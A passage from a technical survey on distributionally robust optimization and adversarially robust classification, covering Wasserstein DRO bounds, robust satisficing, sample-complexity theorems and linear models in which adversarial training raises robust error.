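With L = 1, D = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the shift term falls from 0.5 under ERM to 0.3 under DRO, while the penalty can be as large as 0.2. At that maximum, DRO's total is 0.5, the same as ERM's. DRO improves the bound when the loss of θ* rises more slowly than the steepest loss in the class. If it rises by at most 0.4 per unit of distance, the penalty is at most 0.08 and the total is at most 0.38. Raising r to 0.5 lowers the maximum total to 0.2. Beyond that radius only the penalty changes, and the maximum total reaches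 ERM's 0.5 at r = 1.25. So when θ* is insensitive to the shift, r can overestimate the shift considerably and DRO's bound will still be lower than ERM's.

None of this shows that DRO has the lower loss on T, because the ERM bound may be loose. With ample data and a single best model on P, ERM chooses a model close to θ*. Since T lies within D of P, the loss of θ* on T is at most J_P + Λ_D, or J_P + 0.2 in the example. The ERM bound gave J_P + 0.5 only because it used the steepest slope in the class. Λ_D never exceeds L·max(D − r, 0) + Λ_r, so θ* satisfies the DRO bound at every radius without any robust training. DRO may still find a model that does better on T than θ*, but the bound doesn't prove that it will.

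Li and colleagues give an example of the gap between bounds and actual losses. The loss is |1 − θz| with θ between 0 and 1, and every source observation is z = 1. ERM gives θ = 1, which has zero loss on the source. The worst-case loss within radius r is 1 − θ(1 − r), so DRO also gives θ = 1 whenever r < 1. If the target observations are all z = 1.2, both methods have an actual loss of 0.2. The ERM bound is exactly 0.2, while the DRO bound with r = 0.5 is 0.5. In this example the DRO bound is at least as large as the ERM bound at every radius under 1, although both methods return the same model.

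Once r exceeds 1, DRO switches to θ = 0, whose loss is 1 wherever the data lie. This lowers the loss if the target is z = 3, where θ = 1 has a loss of 2, but raises it if the target is z = 1.5, where θ = 1 has a loss of 0.5, even though the ball contains this target.

### Robust satisficing

Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method that Long and co-authors proposed in 2023. The user chooses an acceptable expected loss τ instead of a radius. The method then looks for the model with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

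E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] ≤ τ + k·W₁(Q, P̂)

Robust satisficing does not use a ball. It allows the loss to exceed τ under any shift, but only in proportion to the size of the shift. The bound on excess target risk has the same form as before, with k·D as the shift term and ε as the penalty, where ε is the gap between τ and the lowest achievable sample loss. Since k is never above L, robust satisficing reduces the slope of the loss, whereas DRO reduces the distance left uncovered. In the example with |1 − θz|, setting ε = 0.6 gives θ = 0.4 and k = 0.4. The resulting model has a loss of 0.6 on the source, compared with zero for ERM, but the model's loss falls to 0.2 if the data move to z = 3.

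Wang and co-authors showed in 2025 work, summarised by Li and his co-authors, that the two methods produce the same family of solutions for convex problems. Here θ = 0.4 is also a DRO solution at r = 1, where every θ has the same worst-case loss. The methods therefore differ in how partial knowledge of the shift is used to choose a setting.

If the size D of the shift is known but its direction is not, DRO can set its radius r to D. For robust satisficing, Li and his co-authors set the target τ to the worst-case loss of the ERM model within the same distance. The penalties in the two bounds then agree up to sampling error, but DRO's shift term is zero while robust satisficing's is still k·D, so the comparison of bounds favours DRO.

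They tested this on a simulated newsvendor who stocks two products. Demand for each averages 50 with a standard deviation of 2. An unsold unit costs 1, and a missing unit costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. Over 500 random shift directions, DRO generally had a lower loss than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO beat ERM when demand moved towards product 2 but could do worse than ERM when it moved towards product 1. The shop has room for 105 units, and the best stock for the unshifted demand already takes up about 103. A cautious newsvendor can therefore add little and must mostly swap one product for the other, so the direction of the shift matters a great deal.

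If one knows the direction but must guess the size, DRO can set r to the guess, and robust satisficing can set τ to the loss that the ERM model would have after a shift of that size. Robust satisficing has the smaller shift term when

guessed size / true size ≤ 1 − k/L

With k = 0.4 and L = 1, this means the guess is at most 60% of the true value. Training for a single shifted distribution also has a penalty no larger than DRO's, up to sampling error, because DRO trains for the worst distribution in the whole ball. When the guess is right or too high, DRO's shift term is zero but its penalty is still larger, so the bounds do not show which method is better.

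The simulation results were also mixed. When demand rose mainly for product 2, DRO and robust satisficing could both beat ERM if the shift was severely underestimated, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. If the shift was overestimated, DRO did better than robust satisficing. When demand rose mainly for product 1, robust satisficing deteriorated quickly as the estimated shift grew, while DRO deteriorated more slowly. In a second simulation, ten stores ordered stock before a rise in demand, and emergency orders cost 30 a unit. When advance orders cost 5 a unit, overestimating the shift made DRO overstock and cost much more than either alternative. When they cost 20, DRO could beat robust satisficing.

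### Radii that leave the model unchanged

In the newsvendor simulation, the DRO adversary can only shift the mean of a normal distribution. This restriction is essential because, as Li and colleagues note, DRO with an unrestricted Wasserstein-1 adversary reduces to ERM for the newsvendor's loss.

Estimating a location under absolute loss is the symmetric case, and the algebra takes one line. The loss of an estimate θ is |θ − x|. Moving an observation by some distance changes this loss by at most that distance, and the adversary achieves the full amount by moving every observation away from θ. Hence

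worst-case loss = mean of |θ − xᵢ| + r

for every θ. For the sample 1, 2, 9, the estimate θ = 2 has a mean loss of 2.67 and θ = 3 has a mean loss of 3. At r = 1 these become 3.67 and 4, and at r = 10 they become 12.67 and 13. The median wins at every radius. In the linear regression of the previous section, by contrast, the penalty was r‖θ‖₁, which differs between models and so can change the choice. A radius influences the chosen model only if some models are more exposed to the adversary than others.

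Classification error under a divergence ball behaves similarly, with consequences for more of machine learning. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that with 0–1 loss, DRO and ERM rank models in the same order as long as the worst-case error is below 1. The adversary can only shift weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the result depends on nothing but the model's error rate R. For a χ² ball,

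worst-case error = R + √(r·R(1 − R))

up to a maximum of 1. At r = 1, an error rate of 10% becomes 40%, and one of 20% becomes 60%. The reported risk is much higher, but the better model is still the better model. At r = 9 both reach 100%, and DRO can no longer tell them apart. The variance penalty could reverse a ranking in the previous section because one of the models there had a loss of 0.21 on every example. With 0–1 loss, the variance is R(1 − R), so it contains no information beyond the error rate.

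Training normally replaces the error rate with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, in which case DRO can return a different classifier from ERM. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single numerical output, any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which puts more weight on badly misclassified examples. If P is fully known and the classifier is unrestricted, some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. The radius can therefore matter when the model class is limited, but they argue that the steeper loss mostly makes training more sensitive to outliers without making the error rate robust to shift.

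They attribute the problem partly to an adversary that can reweight individual examples freely, and propose restricting it with assumptions about the structure of the shift. Group DRO applies one such restriction. In the first section, it ranked models A and B in the opposite order from ERM.

### Setting the radius in practice

The usual method is cross-validation, which fits the model at several radii on part of the training data, measures the average loss on the rest, and keeps the radius with the lowest loss. This requires no knowledge of the shift, but it also provides no information about it, because the held-out examples also come from P. It tunes the radius to reduce overfitting, as one would tune a lasso penalty. With 0–1 loss and a divergence ball, scoring the held-out data by worst-case error does not help, because it picks the same model as average error as long as the worst-case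 error is below 1 (by the theorem of Hu et al.).

Validation on labelled examples from T measures the right quantity but needs a fair number of them. With 100 examples and an error rate near 10%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, unlabelled data from T may be enough to estimate the size of the shift, which can then be used as the radius. A change in that relation cannot be detected from inputs alone. In high dimensions the estimate is also biased upwards, because the gaps between sample points put even two samples from the same distribution some distance apart. With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, an estimated distance of 0.5 might be mostly sampling error. Knowledge of the process behind the shift, such as a forecast that demand will rise by a tenth, can give a size without this bias.

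Other methods calibrate the radius to sampling error. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) describes a method based on simulation. The method draws artificial samples from a range of plausible distributions, computes how far each sample lies from the distribution that produced it, and bases the radius on the largest discrepancies. This requires a believable range of distributions. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives a reference value for the radius from conformal prediction, a technique that widens prediction intervals slightly to guarantee their coverage in finite samples. The resulting radius is a starting point for tuning and does not guarantee that the ball contains P.

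Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, try to make the choice of radius less critical by minimising a weighted average of the worst-case loss and the ordinary sample loss. In the lasso example, putting weight β on the worst case changes the penalty from r‖θ‖₁ to βr‖θ‖₁, which has the same effect as using a smaller radius. Their large-sample theory requires β to shrink faster than n^(−1/2), so the protection against a lasting shift disappears as the sample grows.

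The radius can also vary from one decision to the next. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, trains one model to predict the distribution and another to predict how large a ball around that prediction must be to contain the true distribution. A conformal step then uses held-out cases to adjust the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution at a chosen average rate. This requires past cases that resemble the coming one, including in the size of their prediction errors. In experiments on newsvendor problems, synthetic portfolios, distribution shifts and real financial data, Guo found that learned and calibrated balls could improve reliability but did not necessarily have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

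## Sample-size theorems for adversarially robust classification

Adversarial training aims for low worst-case error itself, whereas the DRO results so far mostly used the worst case to lower ordinary loss or target risk. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error, and several theorems compare the sample complexity for robust error with that for clean error.

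An experiment by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) motivated much of this work. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, they adversarially trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the training set even under attack, but robust test accuracy was only 47%. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to robustness. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small and looked for a simple setting in which they could prove that robustness needs more data.

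### The Gaussian model

Each example has d coordinates and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is

x = yμ + σg

where μ is an unknown vector of length √d and g is a vector of independent standard normal values. Suppose for simplicity that every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1. The noise level is σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. An input the size of a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, and c = 0.5 then gives σ ≈ 3.7, so a single coordinate reveals very little about the label.

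All the coordinates together reveal a great deal. Let the learner take one example (x₁, y₁) and use w = y₁x₁ as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights equal μ plus noise. On a new example the margin is

y w·x = ‖μ‖² + noise = d + noise

The largest noise term is a sum of d products of independent errors, which mostly cancel, and its standard deviation is σ²√d = c²d. In the example, the average margin is 3,072 and the total noise has a standard deviation of about 800, so one training example is enough to achieve a clean error of roughly 1 in 10,000.

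This cancellation does not help against an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to ε, because the margin then falls by ε‖w‖₁, as the first section showed, and absolute values cannot cancel in a sum. The true weights have absolute value 1, but the noisy weights learned from one training example have an average absolute value of about 3.1. At ε = 0.4, the adversary can subtract about 1.23d from an average margin of d, and the classifier gets about 80% of new examples wrong.

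Averaging yᵢxᵢ over n examples reduces the noise in each weight from σ to σ/√n. With n = 14, the noise is about as large as the signal, and the average absolute weight falls to 1.16. At ε = 0.4, the average margin after the attack is about 1,640, more than five standard deviations above zero, so robust error is negligible. Reducing the noise to this level takes about σ² examples, which grows like √d.

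Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for a radius ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. Below that range a single example still suffices, so the gap between clean and robust learning appears only at larger radii. For d = 3,072, the range starts at ε = 0.034.

### Why no learner can avoid the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also show that every learner, linear or not, has an expected robust error close to 1/2 if it sees fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. For this result, they draw the coordinates of μ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate m of μ is the average of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Given the training data, new positive examples are normally distributed around m, and new negative examples around −m with the same spread.

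If no coordinate of m is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and no classifier can do better than guessing. A typical coordinate of m has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which is where the √d and the logarithm come from.

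One fixed shift per class defeats every classifier, so the adversary does not need to know the classifier. The same lower bound therefore applies to DRO if the uncertainty set contains these shifts of the two class means. It applies equally to ERM and adversarial training, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

The √d factor describes how the sample requirement grows with dimension. It does not imply that CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072 and √d is about 55, would need 55 times as many images. At this dimension the lower bound is vacuous for most radii. With σ = d^(1/4) and one training example, the largest coordinate of m is typically about 0.49, so at a radius of 0.25 the shift almost never fits in the allowed ball. The bound becomes informative only when ε²√d is well above 2 log d. Photographs are also not Gaussian, and the next model shows how much the data distribution matters.

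### The Bernoulli model

Here every coordinate of x is 1 or −1, and μ is again a vector of 1s and −1s. Each coordinate of x matches the corresponding coordinate of yμ with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others. Schmidt and colleagues take τ of order d^(−1/4), which makes the clean problem about as hard as in the Gaussian model.

Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, so each coordinate agrees 60% of the time. A learner that uses one example as its weights has an average margin of 400 on new examples, with a standard deviation of about 100, so it rarely errs. Since ‖w‖₁ = 10,000, changing every coordinate by 0.04 removes the average margin. Even a learner that used μ itself as the weights would have an average margin of only 2,000, which a change of 0.2 per coordinate would remove.

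Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is of order τ. For ε above 3τ, no linear classifier has a small robust error, however much data it is trained on. But a non-linear classifier can first round each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1. If ε is below 1, rounding undoes every perturbation exactly, so the single-example classifier applied to the rounded input has the same error with or without the adversary.

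MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so thresholding should also work there. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters and found that the network needed far fewer examples to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, this change alone nearly matched the best robust accuracy then known. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not binary.

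They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number images. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and network sizes. The networks needed many more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. These results agree with the theory, but they come from convolutional networks trained and tested with PGD. A better training method might need fewer examples, whereas the lower bound rules this out in the Gaussian model.

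### Rademacher complexity with an adversary

Other theorems hold for every data distribution. They measure the richness of the model class by its Rademacher complexity, which Gao's bounds for Wasserstein DRO also use. This is the best correlation that any model in the class achieves between its outputs and random signs, +1 or −1, assigned to the training examples, averaged over many draws of the signs. A standard theorem bounds test loss by training loss plus a multiple of this complexity and a small term that accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. To bound robust error, one applies the theorem to the worst-case losses.

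Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, compute the complexity for linear classifiers whose weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, against an adversary that can change each coordinate by ε. They prove that

robust complexity ≤ clean complexity + εW·d^(1/q)/√n, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and that the robust complexity is never below the clean one or below a constant fraction of the extra term. The extra term is easy to derive. The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. When one multiplies these identical amounts by random signs and averages, what remains is about ε‖w‖₁/√n. The largest possible ‖w‖₁ under the constraint is W·d^(1/q).

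For p = 2, which limits the Euclidean length of the weights, the extra term is εW√(d/n). For p = 1, which limits the sum of the absolute weights and so directly limits what the adversary can subtract, the factor d^(1/q) equals 1 and the dependence on dimension disappears. In experiments on MNIST with 1,000 training examples, Yin and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty reduced the robust generalisation gap of a linear classifier, and that the gap grew with the input dimension.

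The guarantee also depends on the norm that limits the adversary. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations bounded in any ℓp norm and characterises when the guarantee depends on the dimension. For example, if the perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε and the weights have Euclidean length at most W, the adversary can reduce a margin by at most εW, and the extra term is at most εW/√n.

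The clean complexity has no explicit factor of d, but for images it still depends on d because the length of an image also grows like √d. If pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the clean complexity for p = 2 is roughly 0.5W√(d/n). At ε = 8/255, a common radius for CIFAR-10, the adversary increases this by only about 6%.

Error can still rise sharply when complexity rises only slightly. In the Gaussian example with one training example and ε = 0.4, the extra term adds about 10% to the complexity, while the error rises from 0.01% to about 80%. The clean bound was already far above the clean error, so we learn little about the errors by comparing the two bounds.

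For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on robust complexity that contains the term ε√(d/n), multiplied by a cap on how much the layers together can stretch their input. A known upper bound on clean complexity depends only logarithmically on the dimension, but it applies to a smaller class of networks, with an additional limit on the weights. Even a tight lower bound on complexity concerns the largest generalisation gap in the class, and the network that training finds may have a much smaller one.

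### Proper and improper learners

The complexity of a class can also rise from very low to infinite when an adversary is present. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. Consider classifiers on a line that answer +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to its left. They can give any single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1, so their VC dimension is 1. By a classical theorem, a learner can reach nearly the lowest clean error in a class, whatever the data distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then sufficient.

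ERM is a proper learner, meaning it always returns a classifier from the class. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members. The classical theorem shows that a proper learner is enough for clean error, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that robust error can require an improper one.

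The construction starts with points so far apart that the balls of allowed perturbations around them do not overlap. Each classifier in the class corresponds to a subset of these balls. It outputs −1 at one off-centre point in each ball of the subset and +1 everywhere else. Every subset has a classifier, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point.

The VC dimension of this class is at most 1. Labelling two locations in all four ways would require a classifier that answers −1 at both. But both locations would then be faults of that classifier alone, so no other classifier could answer −1 at just one of them. By contrast, robust errors can form all 2ᵐ patterns on the centres of m balls. A classifier makes a robust error at a centre exactly when the ball around it contains one of the classifier's faults, and every pattern of faulty balls occurs.

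To defeat a proper learner that sees 100 examples, take 300 balls and keep only the classifiers with exactly 100 faulty ones. Choose one classifier at random and draw the data uniformly from the centres of its 200 sound balls, all with the label +1. Every classifier in the class has zero clean error, and the chosen one also has zero robust error. The learner sees at most 100 of these 200 centres. It can minimise the robust training error by picking a classifier with no faults in the balls it has seen, but that classifier's 100 faults must then lie among the 200 unseen balls. On average, 50 of them fall in the 200 balls that the data come from, so the robust error is about 25%.

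The same argument works for any sample size if we use more balls. By combining the classes for all sample sizes, Montasser and colleagues obtain one class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it has. Adversarial training is a proper learner, so it fails on this class even with a perfect attack and the exact 0–1 loss.

An improper learner can handle the 300 balls by taking a majority vote of any three classifiers. No two share a fault, so the vote is +1 everywhere. More generally, Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary, some improper learner can reach nearly the lowest robust error in the class. However, the number of examples is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. An exponential such as 2ᵛ passes a billion at v = 30, so a class that is learnable in this sense may not be learnable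 in practice.

Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, takes this as a reason to look beyond ERM and proofs that must hold for every model in a class at once. However, the guarantee and the counterexample both concern the worst-case distribution for a class. The classifiers with isolated faults were constructed for the proof, and the theorem does not show that adversarial training of an actual network fails for the same reason.

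### Unlabelled data

Schmidt and colleagues count labelled examples, but robustness mostly requires predictions to stay the same near realistic inputs, which one can check without labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) shows that in the Gaussian model the extra examples needed for robustness can be unlabelled.

They rescale the noise so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for a clean error of at most 1/3. If the dimension is high enough, n₀·4ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples are enough for a robust error of at most 0.1%. Their alternative is self-training:

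1. Average yᵢxᵢ over the n₀ labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Use this classifier to assign a label to each unlabelled input.
3. Average again over the newly labelled inputs, and use the result as the final classifier.

Many of the assigned labels are wrong, but the classifier can tolerate this. If two thirds are right, the correct ones contribute 2μ/3 to the average and the wrong ones −μ/3, leaving μ/3 plus noise. Multiplying all weights by 1/3 doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, and the noise shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. Carmon and colleagues prove that n₀·288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled inputs are enough for the same robust error of 0.1%.

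This is 72 times the number of labelled examples in the supervised guarantee. With n₀ = 10, d = 10 million and ε = 0.25, the formulas give either 2,500 labelled examples or 10 labelled and 180,000 unlabelled ones. If only half of the unlabelled inputs come from the two classes and the rest are irrelevant, the required number of relevant inputs doubles and the total quadruples. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written at the same time, also proves that unlabelled data match labelled data up to constant factors in a simple model.

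Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images and used it to label another 500,000. They then trained a second network on both sets with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model without the extra images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only when combined with robust training.

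These were record results in 2019 but are now of historical interest; later experiments added synthetic images on a larger scale. The SVHN comparison between labelled and unlabelled data is of more lasting interest, because nearly all of the gain came from the extra images rather than their labels. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images, 86.0% after adding 531,000 images without their labels, and 86.4% with those labels restored.

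Conditions in both experiments were favourable. The extra SVHN images came from SVHN itself. The extra CIFAR-10 images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 itself, and Carmon and colleagues selected them with a classifier trained to recognise the ten classes. The experiments therefore support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they show that relevant inputs are the main shortage.

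### The law of robustness

Other theorems concern the size of the model. Suppose a model interpolates n training examples of dimension d with noisy labels. If two nearby inputs have different labels, the model's output must change steeply between them, which makes the model easy to attack. Bubeck and Sellke proved the law of robustness in 2021: a model can interpolate the data while keeping its slope below a constant only if it has at least on the order of n·d parameters. For data the size of CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million parameters.

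Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian data under which any smooth function is close to its average on most inputs. Any one such function is therefore extremely unlikely to match many noisy labels. To find one that does, training must choose from an enormous number of candidate functions, which requires a large number of parameters. The related question of how large a network must be to fit its training data robustly is covered below, under the theory of interpolation.

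A smooth fit to the training data is not the same as low robust test error, and Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, a paper from February 2026, prove a partial link for squared loss. Let v be the variance of the label noise, t the mean squared error on clean training data and L the steepest slope of the model. A perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√t + Lε)². No model can predict the noise, so the robust test error is at least v. Hence

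robust generalisation gap ≥ v − (√t + Lε)²

With v = 0.25, a perfect fit and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. The gap is this large because a smooth interpolating model has robust training error close to zero, while its test error still includes the noise. When Lε reaches 0.5, the bound falls to zero.

A gap of this size is possible only if the class of models is complex enough, which gives a lower bound on the slope. More and colleagues find that this bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as in an earlier law by Wu and co-authors for arbitrary bounded data. As with the Wasserstein radius earlier, the rate comes from the spacing of the sample points, which are about n^(−1/d) apart, because the model must change by a fixed amount between some of them. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound hardly grows with the sample size.

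More and colleagues then restrict attention to models whose robust loss is small on average, since training is likely to select such models. The lower bound on the slope now depends on the radius ε and on a term √(r/n), where r measures how large the robust loss may be. A larger radius weakens the bound. The bound is positive only if the model's overfitting exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d), among other terms, and at the size of CIFAR-10 n^(−1/d) is 0.996. The number of parameters does not appear in either result, and More and colleagues note that it would appear only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They leave classification losses and experiments to future work. Their theorems connect overfitting, slope and the robust gap, but do not show that a larger network will have a lower robust test error.

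## Linear models in which a larger training radius can raise robust error

The lower bounds of the previous section leave open whether adversarial training reaches a lower robust error than ERM. Linear models with exact solutions allow a direct comparison. They also separate the training radius ε_tr, which limits the adversary during training, from the test radius ε_te, which limits the adversary in the evaluation. Experiments usually set the two equal, but in some of these models the best training radius is smaller than the test radius, and in one it is zero.

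### The radius at which every weight becomes zero

Logistic regression without an intercept predicts the sign of w·x and has the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)). An adversary that can change each coordinate by ε_tr lowers every margin by ε_tr‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises

E[log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε_tr‖w‖₁))]

Let m be the mean of y·x, so that m·w is the average margin before the attack. Because the loss is convex, its average is at least the loss at the average margin (Jensen's inequality):

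average loss ≥ log(1 + exp(−m·w + ε_tr‖w‖₁))

The product m·w is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of m. If ε_tr is at least as large as that entry, the exponent is never negative and the loss is at least log 2. The zero classifier, w = 0, has a loss of log 2, so it is optimal. At a smaller radius it is not optimal, because moving the weight of coordinate j away from zero in the direction of mⱼ's sign changes the loss at an initial rate of ½(ε_tr − |mⱼ|), which is negative for the entry with the largest absolute value.

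When m = (0.5, 0.2) and ε_tr = 0.3, the initial rate is −0.1 for the first coordinate and +0.05 for the second, so training gives some weight to the first. Raising ε_tr to 0.6 changes the rates to +0.05 and +0.2, so training returns w = 0.

The threshold depends only on the mean, whereas robust error depends on the whole distribution. Suppose both coordinates are always 1 or −1, and that they match the label independently, the first in 75% of examples and the second in 60%. The mean of y·x is again (0.5, 0.2). Now fix the test radius at 0.6 and vary the training radius:

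- At ε_tr = 0, the weights are about (1.10, 0.41). The attack succeeds unless both coordinates match the label, so robust error is 55%.
- At ε_tr = 0.3, the weights are about (0.52, 0). A change of 0.6 cannot reverse the sign of the first coordinate, so robust error is 25%, the same as clean error.
- At ε_tr = 0.6, the weights are zero. The classifier has to guess, and its error is 50%.

Any training radius from 0.2 to just under 0.5 gives a robust error of 25%. Training at the matching radius of 0.6 does not, because of the logistic loss. The weights (1, 0) would still have a robust error of 25%, but the loss on the quarter of examples they get wrong outweighs the gain on the rest.

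### One signal coordinate among many noisy ones

A moderate training radius helped in that example. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that in another model every increase in the training radius raises robust error at every test radius.

The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = (y·r/2, x̃). The first coordinate is the signal, and r is the distance between the two classes. The other d − 1 coordinates, x̃, are normal noise with standard deviation σ and are independent of the label. The adversary can change only the signal, and by less than r/2, so it never moves an example across the true boundary. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate therefore has zero robust error.

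The training set has fewer than d − 1 examples, so a linear classifier can separate it using the noise alone. Adversarial training returns the robust max-margin classifier, which is the unit-length weight vector that maximises the smallest worst-case margin on the training set. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the same direction if it runs long enough.

Write a for the weight on the signal, b for the length of the noise weights, and γ for the largest margin with which unit-length noise weights can separate the training set. All training examples have an equally strong signal, so the smallest worst-case margin is at most

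a(r/2 − ε_tr) + bγ

with equality for the best noise direction. Since a² + b² = 1, this is largest when a and b are in the ratio (r/2 − ε_tr) to γ. The training attack weakens the signal and leaves the noise untouched, so the classifier shifts its weight towards the noise.

On a new example, the attacked signal contributes a(r/2 − ε_te) to the margin and the noise contributes a normal variable with standard deviation bσ. Hence

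robust error = Φ(−(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te)/(σγ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The training sample determines γ, and the training radius does not affect it. Robust error therefore rises with ε_tr for every sample and every test radius below r/2, including zero. When ε_tr reaches r/2, which is the mean of y times the signal, the signal gets no weight, as in the logistic model.

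Clarysse and colleagues bound γ using the singular values of a random matrix, and the midpoint of their bounds is σ√((d − 1)/n). With σ = 1, r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, the midpoint is 4.47. For this γ and a test radius of 4, robust error is about 0.4% with ε_tr = 0, 3.7% with ε_tr = 2 and 18.5% with ε_tr = 4. At the 95% bounds on γ, which are about 3.1 and 5.9, the error is 10% and 25% with ε_tr = 4, and at most 2% with ε_tr = 0. With n = 500, the midpoint falls to 1.41, and training at radius 4 gives a robust error of about 0.2%.

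Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm by splitting robust error into clean error and susceptibility, the share of examples whose predicted label an attack can change. Adversarial training is meant to lower susceptibility, and it does when r = 6 and the test radius is 2.5. With γ again at the midpoint, raising the training radius from 0 to 2.5 lowers susceptibility from 37% to 21%. But clean error rises from 2% to 37%, so robust error rises from 37% to 48%. With the wider separation of r = 12, clean error rises only to 0.4%. Most of the increase in robust error then comes from higher susceptibility, because the weaker signal leaves many correct predictions close to the decision boundary.

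### Small image data sets

The same reversal occurred in neural networks that Clarysse and colleagues trained on small image sets. On CIFAR-10, the adversary could black out any 2 × 2 pixel square in the image. With 500 training images, adversarial training lowered susceptibility by 2 to 10 percentage points in the four tabulated architectures, but raised clean error by 8 or 9 points. Robust error rose by 2 to 8 points, including from 62% to 68% in ResNet50. The CIFAR-10 runs all used one random subset at each sample size, so the smallest of these differences could be specific to that subset.

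They also used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds, and a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One attack darkened or brightened the bird and another added motion blur to it, and neither altered the background. With 20 training images, adversarial training raised robust error under both attacks, though only slightly for motion blur. Stopping training early reduced the harm but did not remove it. In the lighting experiment, the average robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, both with early stopping.

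More data reversed the result. Adversarial training gave the lower robust error with 50 images for motion blur and from about 200 images for the lighting attack. The result also reversed on CIFAR-10 as the sample grew.

A further test on CIFAR-10 fits the linear model's explanation. During training, Clarysse and colleagues looked for the worst mask among a limited number of promising positions. When they searched more positions, the training attack became stronger, susceptibility fell and robust error rose. The weaker attack did less damage to the signal, although a weak training attack is normally a defect because the network may then fail against a stronger one.

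### The direction of the attack

In both the linear model and the image experiments, the adversary concentrates its perturbation on the part of the input that identifies the class. Clarysse and colleagues call such attacks directed. Their theorem also covers small perturbations with a limited sum of absolute changes (an ℓ1 limit), because the adversary's best attack under that limit changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, which is the signal.

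An ℓ2 adversary in the same linear model would not change which classifier has the largest margin, because it can lower the margin of every unit-length weight vector by exactly ε_tr. In the example with n = 50, the ordinary max-margin classifier has a margin of about 7.5, so ℓ2 adversarial training at any smaller radius returns that same classifier.

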